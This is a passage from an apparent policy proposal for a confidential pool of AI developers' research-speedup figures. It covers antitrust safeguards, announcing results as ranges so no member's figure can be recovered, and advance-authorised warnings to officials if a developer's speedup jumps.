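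6. The members hold no meetings about the results. When technical staff discuss the definition, they follow a published agenda, a competition lawyer attends, and nobody mentions company figures or forecasts. These employees take no part in pricing, in planning how much computing to buy, or in talks about slowing research.

7. Every member remains free to publish its own figure and to automate as much of its research as it likes. The pool sets no targets and does not punish a member for a high result.

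8. Before collecting any data, the members ask the Justice Department for a business review letter and notify the agencies under the joint research law. They do not change the pool's rules afterwards without checking again.

Because the pool announces wide ranges instead of exact means, members can publish their own figures with less risk of exposing another member's. Suppose four of five members publish figures of 1.3, 1.5, 1.6 and 2.0, and the pool announces a mean between 1.5 and 2.5. The five figures must add up to between 7.5 and 12.5, so the fifth developer's figure lies between 1.1 and 6.1. Its rivals could probably have guessed that already, whereas an exact mean would let them calculate the figure.

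Under the rules, the public result cannot appear quickly enough to help in an emergency. If one developer's speedup jumped from 2 to 6 in January 2027, the 2027 result would not appear for another 18 months, and even then it would not identify the company. Each developer would therefore have to authorise the collector in advance to warn officials in confidence as soon as that developer's speedup passed a set level. A fast developer might refuse to join on those terms, so the warnings would work better if the law required them.
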